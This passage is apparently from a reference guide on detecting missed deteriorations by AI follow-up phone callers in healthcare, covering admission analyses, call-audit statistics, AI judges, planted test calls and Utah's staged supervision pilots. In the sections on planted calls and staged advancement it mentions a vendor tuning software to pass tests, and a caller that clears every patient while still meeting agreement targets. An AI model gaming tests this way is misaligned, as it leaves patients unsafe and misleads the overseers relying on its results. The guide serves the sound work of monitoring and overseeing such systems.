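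Most of the events a search finds are not misses. *Returns After Discharge From the Emergency Department Observation Unit* describes 333 patients who came back within 14 days. Two physicians judged that 215 of the returns were related to the first visit and that 15, or one in 22 of all returns, were potentially avoidable. Even a death may not be a miss. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance* reports that 70 emergency callers with suspected Covid-19 died or needed organ support after the service had not initially sent an ambulance. The researchers could not tell how many were dying patients for whom care at home was the right choice.

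Someone therefore has to read the records. Hospitals can reduce the number to read by using electronic triggers, programs that search for events such as an unexpected return to an emergency department. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that current triggers flag many records with nothing wrong in them. It proposes having a language model extract the diagnoses and software then discard cases in which the later illness could not plausibly have caused the earlier symptoms.

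When a patient doesn't return, that is weak evidence that their care was good. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the Kenyan study of clinic visits, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Those given inappropriate medicines may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. An AI caller that wrongly reassures someone could also make them less likely to seek further care.

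A hospital can search its own admissions every day. National records take longer, and the Covid-19 study appeared almost two years after the calls.

### Counting admissions above the expected number

Some patients would be admitted to hospital after a no-concern call no matter how good the caller was. Liberman and Newman-Toker describe a method called SPADE that estimates how many admissions there are beyond those expected by chance. It pairs a symptom with a dangerous disease that can cause it. Their main example is dizziness, which can be the first sign of a stroke but which doctors often attribute to a harmless inner-ear problem.

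A look-back analysis starts with patients who have the disease and checks their earlier visits. Among about 190,000 patients in hospital with a stroke, an unusually large number had been sent home from an emergency department with "benign" dizziness in the previous two weeks. Visits for back or abdominal pain showed no such pattern. A look-forward analysis starts with patients who had the symptom and checks what happened to them later. Among about 30,000 patients sent home with dizziness, strokes were unusually common over the next 30 days, but heart attacks were not. Heart attacks serve as a control because patients who were simply in poor health would have had more of both.

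Choosing a specific pair is important because counts of all return visits are a poor guide to errors, as Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) note in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a hospital could apply the method to an AI caller. The caller rings patients ten days after a hip or knee replacement and closes 48,000 calls with no concern. In 8,000 of those calls, the patient mentioned a sore calf, which is common after the operation but can also mean a blood clot. The expected numbers come from the other 40,000 patients, scaled down to 8,000.

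| Week after the call | Clot admissions among 8,000 patients with a sore calf | Expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 56 | 23 | 33 |

The excess suggests that the caller missed about 33 patients whose sore calf was a sign of a clot. It is largest just after the call and then disappears, as expected if the clots were already forming. If admissions for an unrelated problem, such as a urine infection, did not also rise, the hospital could be fairly confident that these patients were not just frailer than the rest.

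Working back from hospital admissions reveals the same warning sign. In the first two weeks, 116 of the cleared patients were admitted with a clot. Of these, 46 (40%) had mentioned a sore calf, compared with 17% of all cleared patients. The hospital should lower the threshold for handing off patients with sore calves.

The comparison group has to be at the same stage of recovery, because the risk of a clot falls as the weeks pass. If the hospital used the rate six months after surgery as its baseline, the early weeks would show an excess of clots even if the caller had missed nobody.

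SPADE also depends on what the caller recorded. If it misheard "my calf's sore" and recorded no symptom, the patient goes into the comparison group, and a later clot raises the expected number instead of the excess. Comparing everyone the caller cleared with all patients at the same stage would not help, because if the caller cleared every patient, the two groups would be identical and there would be no excess. The 33 is therefore a minimum, and the hospital would still want to review some of the other admissions.

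Many misses never lead to an admission. Liberman and Newman-Toker note that fewer than 20% of patients with a minor stroke or a brief warning stroke have a major one within 90 days, so there are probably at least five missed diagnoses for each one followed by a major stroke. The method also works badly for diseases that worsen slowly, and when they wrote, nobody had directly validated it against an independent standard. They suggest the most convincing test would be to improve diagnosis and see whether the excess shrinks.

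A health system can probably update its figures for common problems every three to six months, using 6 to 12 months of data. That is too slow to help the patients included in the figures, and an individual doctor sees too few cases to get a result. An AI caller has an advantage over an individual doctor because the same software may make tens of thousands of calls. The hospital should analyse each version of the software separately, because a combined average could hide an update that makes the caller worse.

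### What examinations found after Dora's no-concern calls

Examinations can find problems that a search for emergency visits would miss. In the British study of Dora, 11 of the 117 patients whom the AI caller cleared had an unexpected change in treatment. Ten of the changes followed planned reviews, and one followed an unplanned visit by a patient whose inflammation had returned 44 days after the call. If Meinert and colleagues had counted only unplanned visits, they would have found one of the 11 patients, and none in the first two weeks.

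The number also depended on how many patients the hospitals saw. All 37 cleared patients in London had a review within three months, and eight had a change in treatment. In Oxford, where routine patients don't normally have a hospital follow-up, only 39 of 80 had a review, and three had a change. London also tended to see patients sooner, when inflammation from the operation is more likely to be present.

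Not all of the findings were dangerous. Besides the patients with inflammation or retinal swelling, Wanten and colleagues reported one patient with an unexpected focusing error after the operation and one with early clouding of the membrane behind the new lens.

Because the examination in the Dutch study came so soon after Dora's second call, the four problems it found were probably already present during that call. Three had no symptoms, and the fourth was a case of double vision.

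Dora does not seem to have misunderstood any of the patients in these 15 cases, because clinicians who heard the same calls did not detect the problems either. The four British patients whom Dora misjudged, by the ophthalmologist's standard, were not among them.

When a hospital finds a missed deterioration, it can start with the recording of the call. If the patient described a warning sign and the software misheard or underrated it, the AI caller made an error. If the recording contains no warning sign, a clinician can ask whether the patient had symptoms that day. If the patient had symptoms but the AI caller didn't ask about them, that suggests a gap in the script. This may have happened with the Dutch patient with double vision, though the clinician who phoned in the first week had not detected it either. It may also have happened with the British patients who did not mention their mild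 symptoms.

Even a nurse asking excellent questions by telephone would have missed the three Dutch patients without symptoms. Finding such patients requires an examination. Weeks later, it is harder to tell whether a patient had symptoms at the time of the call, because a patient who now knows the diagnosis may remember symptoms that seemed unimportant then.

### Ringing or examining a random share of cleared patients

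In routine use, a hospital could have a clinician examine or phone a random sample of cleared patients within a day or two of the AI call. If it examined everyone, it would have no reason to use an AI caller. The clinician should also assess some flagged patients without knowing which ones were flagged, since someone who expects a patient to be well may ask fewer questions.

A callback can find a misheard answer or a symptom the script left out, and it gives results sooner than any search of hospital records. An examination can also find inflammation that the patient doesn't feel, which a callback would miss, but patients have to travel for it, and those who are frail or feel well may not come.

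A random sample can become biased if many of the patients in it can't be reached. The Kenyan clinics' routine calls eight days after a visit collected outcomes for only 38.5% of the visits in the study. If a hospital samples a random tenth of its cleared patients but reaches only four in ten of them, it will have outcomes only for people who answer the phone, and they may not be representative of all cleared patients.

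Hospital records can show what happened to some of the patients who are lost to follow-up. *Safety assessment of a redirection program using an electronic application for low-acuity patients* followed people whom an emergency department had sent to a clinic instead. Of the 642 who went to the clinic and completed a second questionnaire, 4.8% returned unexpectedly to the emergency department within a week. Another 338 were lost to follow-up, but hospital records showed that 5.3% of them had returned to the same department. The similar rates are reassuring, but these patients had minor problems, and the search would not have found visits to other hospitals.

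### A second automated check a few days later

A text message or second AI call is cheap enough to offer to every cleared patient. It can reveal problems that the first call missed or that developed later, such as a wound that looked fine on Monday but is leaking by Thursday. The hospital gets the patient's answer the same day.

How much a second check catches depends on why the first call failed. Suppose 100 patients are deteriorating and the first call misses ten. If the second check misses one in ten of those by chance, only one patient remains undetected. But if a badly worded question caused five of the ten misses and the second check repeats that question, it will probably miss those five again. Different wording would help, as would a text with an open question such as "What has changed since we spoke?"

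Patients who can't manage a phone call may do better with a text, but some will ignore it and a very ill patient may be unable to reply, so the hospital should not count silence as a sign of recovery. It also can't treat a symptom first reported on Thursday as proof that Monday's call was wrong, unless the patient says the symptom was already there on Monday.

### Complaints and investigations of NHS 111

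Staff reports and complaints are easy to collect and can reveal failures that no one thought to search for, but they miss nearly all other failures. In the Kenyan study, staff filed 12 safety reports from almost 40,000 visits, two of them about deaths. Physicians who read a random sample of the records found far more errors. The published results imply that about three in ten visits contained a diagnostic error, although pairs of physicians often disagreed about which visits had one.

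A missed deterioration can take a long time to recognise, as the death of William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, shows. His mother, Melissa Mead, rang NHS 111 in December 2014. The Independent reported that she told BBC Radio 4 the service had rated his condition as non-urgent and promised a callback within six hours. A doctor rang after three hours, and William died within 12 hours of that conversation.

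William Mead's death was at first put down to natural causes. An inquest six months later found that he had died of treatable blood poisoning from a chest infection, according to BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'*. NHS England (2016) then investigated his whole care and sought answers to his mother's questions. It identified missed opportunities at GP appointments, in the out-of-hours call and at NHS 111, according to a government statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *William Mead* (2016).

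NHS England (2016) accepted that it needed to review how well the 111 questions detected sepsis, and delayed a software release so that it could include changes to the questions for young children. The new version went live in May 2016, almost 17 months after William died. A search for any death within a day of a non-urgent call could have found his case much earlier, whatever cause of death the doctors had given.

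Families also brought the second group of deaths to light. England's health safety investigators, now called HSSIB, learned of concerns about NHS 111 during the pandemic through a public partnership group, then held focus groups with families. HSSIB's *NHS 111’s response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic* describes four men who died in April 2020 after repeated calls.

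One of them, Vincenzo, was 62 and had diabetes. Phone data show that he or his family tried to reach NHS 111 nine times, and three of the calls connected. His family said someone told him on the first of these calls to stay at home. The ambulance service that handled the call could find no record of it and suggested he had hung up before anyone answered. Three days later, a clinician rang him back and advised him to keep caring for himself at home. The company responsible had not set up recording on that phone extension, and nobody had saved the first call handler's referral.

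The investigators received no recordings from the special Covid-19 phone service, and paused the investigation for several months because they lacked data. They recommended that future contracts for such services require recording.

All four families had rung several times, which suggests that repeat contact could be a faster warning sign than a complaint. A hospital could send any patient who contacts it again after a no-concern call straight to a clinician. This would help some patients before they came to harm, but it would not find most missed deteriorations. In the study by Marincowitz and colleagues, 88% of the patients who died or needed organ support had contacted NHS 111 only once.

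The case of Ali, another of the four men, shows why a hospital needs a record of each decision as well as of the call. On his third call, the triage software's result was to send an ambulance, subject to a clinician's check. The clinician instead advised him to stay at home, and he collapsed and died later that day. Someone who saw only the final advice could have blamed the software. A hospital that uses an AI caller should therefore keep the recording, the transcript, the software version, the original triage result and the name of anyone who changed it.

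## How many calls must be audited, and who can audit them?

In a call audit, a reviewer listens to a recording and scores it against set criteria. This lets a service look for missed deteriorations without waiting for patients to appear in hospital records. Telephone triage services staffed by people have audited calls for years, but mostly to check how staff work, not to count rare misses.

### What a human auditor scores

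The Danish panel that compared nurses with GPs used the 24-item Assessment of Quality in Telephone Triage (AQTT). Eleven items cover the medical content, such as whether the triagist asked the essential questions, nine cover communication, and four ask for an overall impression. Most items have a five-point scale. *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, a Norwegian study, gives the scale's wording, in which 1 means the triagist wrongly left something out, possibly endangering the patient, and 3 means just sufficient. The triage decision has its own seven-point scale, from severe undertriage to severe overtriage.

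In earlier tests of the AQTT, assessors agreed satisfactorily on whether an item was poor (1 or 2) or sufficient (3 to 5), so Graversen and colleagues compared the professions on that distinction. Only one physician scored each call, after two days of training. The study therefore can't show how often two physicians would have agreed about a particular miss.

Overall impressions could be misleading. The panel gave nurses a lower median score than GPs for overall professional quality (6 against 7 out of 10), even though the nurses did better on several medical items and undertriaged about half as often. Older Dutch instruments had a different weakness, because they mainly scored communication and focused less on the medical decision (Smits, Keizer and colleagues, 2017, *Development and testing of the KERNset*).

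A scripted AI caller would score well on many AQTT items because it politely asks every question on its list, but it could still record the wrong answer. An auditor should therefore compare what the patient said with what the software recorded, and then check whether the decision was right.

Graversen and colleagues left out calls with poor sound, language difficulties or an abrupt end, which made the comparison between professions cleaner. An audit of an AI caller would also have to include these calls, because the AI is especially likely to miss a deteriorating patient in them.

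### How many calls services audit now

The licences for NHS 111 services require call audits, according to NHS England (2018). Call handlers use decision software called NHS Pathways, and NHS Digital's *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)* states that every user has some live calls audited. Staff who are inexperienced, work infrequently or fall below the minimum standard have more calls audited. The page doesn't give the number of calls for either group.

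South East Coast Ambulance Service answers both 111 and 999 calls. Its policy, *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025), sets three audits a month for staff who consistently work safely. It sets six for new staff, those with persistent problems and those who take fewer than 200 calls a month, or five if the auditor can use only recordings. The pass mark is 86%.

Auditors at SECAmb need accreditation, and only a clinical auditor can audit a clinician's triage. The auditors meet every three months to keep their scoring consistent. Ideally they listen to most of the calls live, and they must take over if a patient is in immediate danger.

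Auditing three calls a month is enough to reveal a bad habit. If a call handler asks too few essential questions in 28% of calls, as the Danish nurses did, three audits have a 63% chance of including one of those calls, and a year's 36 audits are almost certain to include one. But if an AI caller misses a deteriorating patient in 0.2% of its calls, as in the first example in this reference, 36 audits have only a 7% chance of including a miss.

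It is also unclear how a rule written for individual workers applies to software. A hospital could count an AI caller that makes 10,000 calls a month as one worker and audit three of those calls. It could also count it as 50 workers with 200 calls each and audit 150. Neither approach bases the sample size on how rare misses are.

Audits also have to reach people who can act on them. NHS England reported that feedback to NHS 111 staff did not always come in time to prevent similar incidents, and that services did not analyse audit results across the whole organisation. That wider analysis is essential for an AI caller because its faults affect every patient. Audit records can also be hard to obtain. When the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health and care regulator, inspected the NHS 111 service in north-east England, it asked for sample audits of senior health advisors and did not receive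 them (*Ambulance Headquarters, Bernicia House Inspection report*, 2023).

Some monitoring covers every call without anyone listening. NHS Digital's *Urgent and Emergency Care Continuous Quality Improvement API* requires phone services to submit their triage data in real time. This data can reveal a sudden drop in transfers to clinicians, but the drop alone doesn't show whether patients are less safe, as with Polaris.

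### What a clean audit proves

If a caller misses a patient in a share r of its calls, the chance that n randomly chosen calls contain no miss is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If auditors hear n calls and find no misses, the highest miss rate still plausible is the one that would produce a clean audit 5% of the time. That rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that an AI caller misses patients in fewer than 1 in 1,000 calls, auditors must hear 3,000 calls without finding a miss. If they find one, they need about 4,700 calls in total, with no second miss.

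Suppose an AI caller makes 10,000 calls a month and misses 20 patients.

| Calls audited each month | Chance that the audit finds no miss | Highest plausible miss rate after a clean month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 63% |
| 100 | 82% | 3% |
| 150 | 74% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A hospital that audits 1% of calls would find no misses in about 82% of months, and in about one year in eleven it would find none all year. Ufonia's reviewers checked at least 10% of Dora's calls at the two English trusts. In this example, checking that share would reveal a miss in most months.

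Listening to 3,000 calls takes 500 hours at ten minutes each. At 100 calls a month, the audit takes two and a half years. The company may have changed the software several times by then, and a clean record for an old version is weak evidence about a new one.

Even if the AI caller misses only one deteriorating patient per 1,000 calls, it misses one in 20 of these patients when 2% of calls involve deterioration, and half of them when 0.2% do.

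### Misses that the auditor overlooks

The rule of three assumes that auditors recognise every miss they hear. If they recognise only a share s, the highest plausible miss rate after a clean audit of n calls rises to 3/(n × s). An auditor who catches 70% of misses would need about 4,300 clean calls instead of 3,000 to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, and one who catches half would need 6,000.

A hospital can estimate s by slipping recordings with known misses into an auditor's normal work. If the auditor finds 35 of 50, s is about 70%, though it could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. The recordings should include subtle misses, such as a call in which the patient says "yes" to floaters and "no" when asked again, because almost anyone would notice an ignored report of chest pain.

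A second auditor helps if the two make different mistakes. Two people who each catch 70% of misses would together catch 91% if their errors were independent, but both are likely to overlook the same calm, plausible answers. If a patient has no symptoms, listening to more recordings won't reveal the problem.

### Listening to more of the riskier calls

Auditors can find more misses in the same time if they choose calls where a miss is more likely. These might be calls where the software repeated a question, had low confidence in an answer or lost the connection. SECAmb does something similar in months when its auditors pick random calls about one condition, such as chest pain.

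Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 calls fall into the riskier group and contain 15 of the 20 misses. If auditors listen to 80 calls from this group and 20 of the others, they will find no miss in about 28% of months, compared with about 82% if they chose all 100 at random.

They then have to weight the results. Each audited call from the riskier group stands for 12.5 calls, and each of the others stands for 450. One miss in the riskier group therefore gives an estimate of 12.5 misses that month. Without the weights, one miss in 100 audited calls would give an estimate of 100 misses.

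This method is good for finding faults but poor for proving that the caller is safe. After a year, the auditors would have heard only 240 of the ordinary calls. Even if they found no misses in those, the ordinary calls could still contain up to about 112 misses a month. If a year of entirely random audits found no misses, the limit for all calls would be about 25 a month. A hospital that wants to do both needs to audit a larger random sample alongside the riskier calls.

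### An AI judge that reads every transcript

Software could check all 10,000 calls. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges of conversations between patients and clinical AI systems. They released their data and tools so that other researchers can repeat the tests. Eight of the paper's twelve authors worked for Ufonia, and most of the others were at the University of York.

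AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist first used a standard engineering method to work out how the system could fail at each thing it should do. They listed 17 kinds of patient input, 28 expected behaviours and 40 hazards. For example, the system should not assume an answer when a patient is unsure about a symptom, and it should ask the patient to clarify when a reply is cut off or wrongly transcribed.

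A language model then wrote 80 safe conversations about ten kinds of care, including cataract follow-up and heart failure. It rewrote each conversation twice, adding a hazard each time, which produced 160 hazardous transcripts. Six language models judged all 240 transcripts. Ten clinicians judged 24 each, taking about five minutes per transcript.

Lim and colleagues compared the judges by F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a hazard. Sensitivity here is the share of hazardous transcripts that the judge flags. The formula is

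F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect judge and falls sharply if either precision or sensitivity is low. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.96, with a precision of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 0.999. The clinicians had an F1 of 0.94 and a sensitivity of 0.95, so they missed about one hazard in 20 even with the list of hazards on the screen.

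The difference between Gemini and the clinicians could be due to chance, although the paper presents it as Gemini outperforming them. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's F1, 0.938 to 0.977, includes the clinicians' score. The answer key also came from the instructions to the model that wrote the transcripts, so a clinician who judged a supposedly safe conversation dangerous was marked wrong, even if that model had introduced a hazard by accident.

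### What the same judge would do with real calls

Two-thirds of the test transcripts contained a hazard, but only 0.2% of the 10,000 calls in the example contain a miss. The table applies the test's sensitivity and specificity to those calls, which assumes that missed patients are as easy to detect as the planted hazards. Many of the planted hazards were minor faults, such as repeating a question.

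| Judge | F1 in the test | Misses found, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 20 | 1,597 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.94 | 18 | 699 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.92 | 17 | 399 |
| Clinicians | 0.94 | 19 | 1,597 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 would fall from 0.96 to about 0.02, because only one in 81 of its flags would be correct. It could still be very useful. People who listened to the 1,617 calls it flagged would find all 20 misses, while the same number of random calls would contain about three. But listening to the flagged calls would take about 270 hours a month. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, listeners would find 18 of the 20 misses in about 120 hours, which many hospitals might prefer despite the lower F1.

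These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms. A hospital should test its chosen judge on its own calls and report sensitivity and specificity separately, since F1 alone doesn't show how many calls staff would have to check.

### How AI judges score hand-offs

Lim and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge five language models in 2,100 conversations with a simulated patient. The models behaved correctly in only 18% of conversations where the patient reported an emergency related to their care, and in 33% of those where the emergency was unrelated.

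To count towards the 18%, a model had to recognise the danger, give the emergency advice set for that kind of call and then continue with its questions, so the other 82% can include emergencies that the model recognised. A model could also fail by being too cautious, because the list of hazards includes telling a patient to call an ambulance when the instructions don't support it. A hospital that wants the AI caller to stop asking questions and transfer the patient at once would have to change the rule before using the judge, or the judge would mark a correct transfer as a fault.

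*PatientAgentBench*, from Amazon's health AI group, tests whether models ask about symptoms before acting on a request. It gave ten models the same 1,200 scenarios with simulated patients, and a panel of AI judges scored each conversation on 102 criteria. Triage was acceptable in 32% of conversations for the weakest models and 88% for the strongest. Models often carried out an administrative request without checking whether the patient needed urgent care.

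The paper illustrates this with two hypothetical systems that receive the same request for an appointment. One books it correctly without asking how severe the problem is. The other asks, identifies a risk from the patient's medicines and arranges an urgent video consultation. A judge that checked only for a valid booking would pass both. Even the strongest models failed on clinical safety in 1% to 3% of cases, for example by leaving out crisis contacts in an emergency.

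The AI judges' scores were within one point of licensed clinicians' scores, on a five-point scale, 79% to 93% of the time. Clinicians were that close to each other about as often, or less often. Two judges choosing scores at random would be that close 52% of the time, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. These figures also don't measure how often the AI judges and clinicians agreed on whether a patient needed a hand-off.

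### What an AI judge could overlook

Simulated patients may be easier to understand than real ones. To test how natural their simulated patients seemed, Lim and colleagues showed 13 members of the public four pairs of written conversations, one with a real patient and one with a simulated patient in each pair. In three pairs, most people thought the simulated patient was more realistic. In one pair, the real patient explained exactly when and how they took a weekly tablet, while the simulated one was only "pretty sure". Some participants found hesitant answers more natural.

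Simulated patients can therefore sound suitably vague, but it is harder for them to imitate someone who has stopped noticing that they are breathless. The patients in the 240 test transcripts were told not to reveal how severe a symptom was until asked, but they still knew that they had it. A better test would use recordings of real patients whose later records showed that they had been deteriorating. Lim and colleagues agree that future tests need real clinical conversations.

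The judge may also make the same mistakes as the caller. If both use the same language model, both may classify "my legs are a bit heavy" as harmless. Suppose such shared errors cause 10 of the 20 misses, and the judge catches 95% of the other 10. It would find nine or ten misses, compared with 19 if it caught 95% of all 20. In the MATRIX comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and the highest-scoring of the five models, at 69%. It may have been the best model, but using a judge from another company would have made the result more convincing.

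Using a different model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same text. A hospital should therefore have people listen to a random sample of the calls that the judge passed. In the example, Gemini would pass about 8,400 calls a month. If people listened to 300 of them and found no misses, there could still be about 84 misses among the rest, by the rule of three.

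Transcription errors can also mislead the judge. If a patient says "now" and the software writes "no", the judge reads a clear denial and an appropriate reply. MATRIX used only text, and the test of the judges left out the hazards involving unclear or wrongly transcribed replies. Lim and colleagues write that adding speech and timing will be crucial for use in practice.

One remedy is to run a second speech recogniser on the recording and send the call to a person if the two transcripts differ on a symptom. This would miss errors that both recognisers make, as can happen with a strong accent or a bad phone line. A judge that works from the audio could detect laboured breathing, but hospitals would need to test it carefully, because the audio model's results in the Ufonia study of frustrated replies depended heavily on its instructions. Human auditors should play the recording before they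 read the transcript, because a written "no" could influence what they hear.

### Planted test calls

A hospital can also test its AI caller with people who pretend to be patients, as Derkx and colleagues did with the Dutch out-of-hours centres. An AI follow-up caller makes the calls, so the hospital would create a test patient record with a tester's phone number and wait for the software to call.

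The tester might be an older person with a regional accent, on a poor mobile connection, who mentions a sore calf only if the caller asks about pain. This call tests the speech recognition, the questions and the decision together, which a judge that reads transcripts does not. If the hospital lets the hand-off continue, the call also tests whether a nurse rings back in time. The hospital should schedule such tests so they don't delay care for real patients, and stop them before anyone sends an ambulance.

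Planted calls measure sensitivity efficiently because every tester can report a serious problem. If the AI caller flags all 100 testers, its miss rate for similar patients is probably below 3%. If 2% of patients are deteriorating, auditors would have to listen to about 5,000 random calls to hear 100 of them. A hospital could repeat the 100 test calls after every major software update.

The result applies only to the problems the hospital thought to include, and testers may describe them more clearly than patients do. New scenarios should come from real misses, with the details changed to protect the patient. The hospital should not share the scripts or phone numbers with the company that makes the caller, because the company could adjust the software to pass the test.

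## How closely must people supervise the caller, and what does the law require?

An audit usually finds a miss after the patient has gone without care. Closer supervision can prevent some misses because a clinician can step in during the call or soon after it, but it also uses staff time that the AI caller is meant to save.

### Four levels of supervision

The table compares four levels of supervision for 1,000 completed calls, assuming that each call lasts ten minutes and a clinician takes two minutes to read a report. The hours exclude callbacks to flagged patients, which would take about 61 hours at the rate Dora flagged patients in routine use.

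| Supervision | Staff hours | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician listens live and can take over | 167 | Misheard answers, laboured breathing, vague answers that need another question | Problems the patient can't feel |
| Clinician reads every report before anything happens | 33 | Worrying combinations of symptoms that the software cleared | Symptoms missing from the report |
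| Clinician reviews flagged calls only | Callbacks only | False alarms, and flagged patients who need faster care | Every patient the software wrongly cleared |
| Clinician listens to a random 10% afterwards | 17 | Faults that would affect later patients | Most individual misses |

When the two Dutch patients reported floaters and then denied them, a live listener could have asked about the first answer, while someone reading the report would have seen only the second. Dora flagged both patients for other reasons. Otherwise, a clinician who reviewed only flagged calls would never have heard of them.

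Live listening takes a lot of staff time for what it finds. In the British study, listeners flagged four patients whom Dora had not, and none of the four needed further care. At ten minutes a call, listening to all 195 calls would have taken about 32 hours, enough time for a nurse to make the calls instead. Live listening makes most sense while a system is new and nobody knows how it will fail. Even then, a listener's attention may drift, because if 2% of patients are deteriorating, there are 49 uneventful calls for each call with a deteriorating patient.

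Reading every report is closer to how the NHS uses Dora, as Sevgi and colleagues describe it. A hospital could make the reports more useful by attaching short recordings of the patient's answers to red-flag questions. Two 20-second clips per call would add about 11 hours of listening per 1,000 calls, and would let the clinician hear a "yes" that the software had missed.

### Utah's staged supervision of AI prescribing

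A hospital can change its level of supervision over time. Utah is piloting AI prescribing under supervision that loosens in stages. None of these systems is a follow-up caller, but the state publishes more of its conditions than most hospitals do.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its app diagnoses acne and issues initial prescriptions for topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, which lasts at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which lasts at least eight weeks and covers up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

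Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter targets, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Pilot | Approval beforehand | Every case reviewed afterwards | Agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 95% |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% |

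To advance, Nolla also needs zero serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company that misses a target does not advance, however much time has passed. The office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, which is a sensible condition for an AI caller too.

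Legion's AI must hand the patient off at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. But TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. That could mean three working days if a business day has eight hours, and the clinician may take longer to review the case once it is in the queue.

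The state's first such pilot, with a company called Doctronic, drew strong objections. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects to the staged design itself in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), because human review becomes occasional after the early cases.

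The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents in a status report from about three months after launch. A clinician was still authorising every request then, so the result shows little about how safe the AI would be on its own.

### What 100 or 500 cases can reveal

Suppose an AI prescriber makes a serious error for one patient in 1,000. The chance of at least one such error is about 10% in the first 100 patients and about 39% in the first 500. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 500 patients is still compatible with a rate as high as one in 170. This may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm. Nolla chose acne partly because it is low risk.

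The same conditions would be much too weak for a follow-up caller. If 2% of patients need a clinician, 100 calls will include about two such patients. A caller that cleared everyone would agree with the clinician in 98% of calls and pass a 95% target. It could move to the next stage unless one of those two patients came to serious harm.

That caller would fail Legion's second target, over 99%, but would meet it if only 0.5% of patients needed a clinician. A hospital should therefore base the stages on how many ill patients the caller has spoken to and how many of them it flagged. If it flags 30 out of 30, it probably catches at least 90% of similar patients. If 2% of patients need a clinician, it takes about 1,500 calls to reach 30 of them, and a clinician must check every call by some means other than reading the AI's report.

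Nolla's first stage uses two physicians, whereas the British Dora study had one per call. If the two physicians record their decisions separately, the company can compare how often the AI agrees with them to how often they agree with each other. An AI that agrees with physicians 95% of the time is doing well if the physicians agree with each other 94% of the time, but less well if they agree 99% of the time.

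The prescription-renewal pilots also have a safeguard that follow-up calls lack, because a pharmacist sees each prescription and can send it to a physician. A call that raises no concern may leave nothing for anyone to review. A hospital that moves to reviewing only a sample of an AI caller's calls should therefore also search for later admissions among the patients the caller cleared.

### What should send a caller back a stage

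Utah's published conditions focus on when a system may advance to less supervision. A hospital also needs rules for when to return the caller to closer supervision, and should write them before the first call, because nobody yet depends on the staff time the caller saves.

People should go back to reviewing every call when the caller gets a new language model, even if the company describes it as an improvement. The new model may understand accents better but be more likely to underrate chest pain that a patient plays down. If the only change is a corrected pronunciation of a medicine's name, a set of planted test calls would probably be enough. Changes to the questions, the speech recogniser or the hand-off threshold need an intermediate level of review, because each can make the caller miss patients whom the old version caught.

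A new patient group should start at the first stage, while the existing group stays at its current stage. Utah made a similar change to the Doctronic pilot. The AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that it now needs 250 within each group of medicines. Under the old rule, 240 blood-pressure renewals could have helped the AI advance in a group where it had handled only ten prescriptions. Similarly, 5,000 good calls after cataract surgery are poor evidence of how well the AI will handle calls about heart failure, or calls in Turkish about cataract surgery.

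After one serious miss, the hospital should return to closer supervision until someone finds the cause. If the patient had no symptoms, the hospital can go back to sampling. If the software misread a common answer, every patient who gave that answer is at risk, and staff should ring those it recently cleared. Staff should also temporarily return to reading every report if hand-offs fall without explanation, since the fall may mean more misses.

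### When an AI caller is a medical device in the United States

American law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress has excluded some functions, including administrative support such as booking appointments. It has also excluded some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the reasons for the advice. That exclusion doesn't cover advice given directly to patients.

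An AI caller that books visits is therefore probably not a device, but a caller that decides whether a patient's chest pain needs a doctor looks much more like a device. A company could still argue that its caller only collects answers for clinicians to assess. That argument is stronger if a clinician reads every report, including those from calls that raised no concern.

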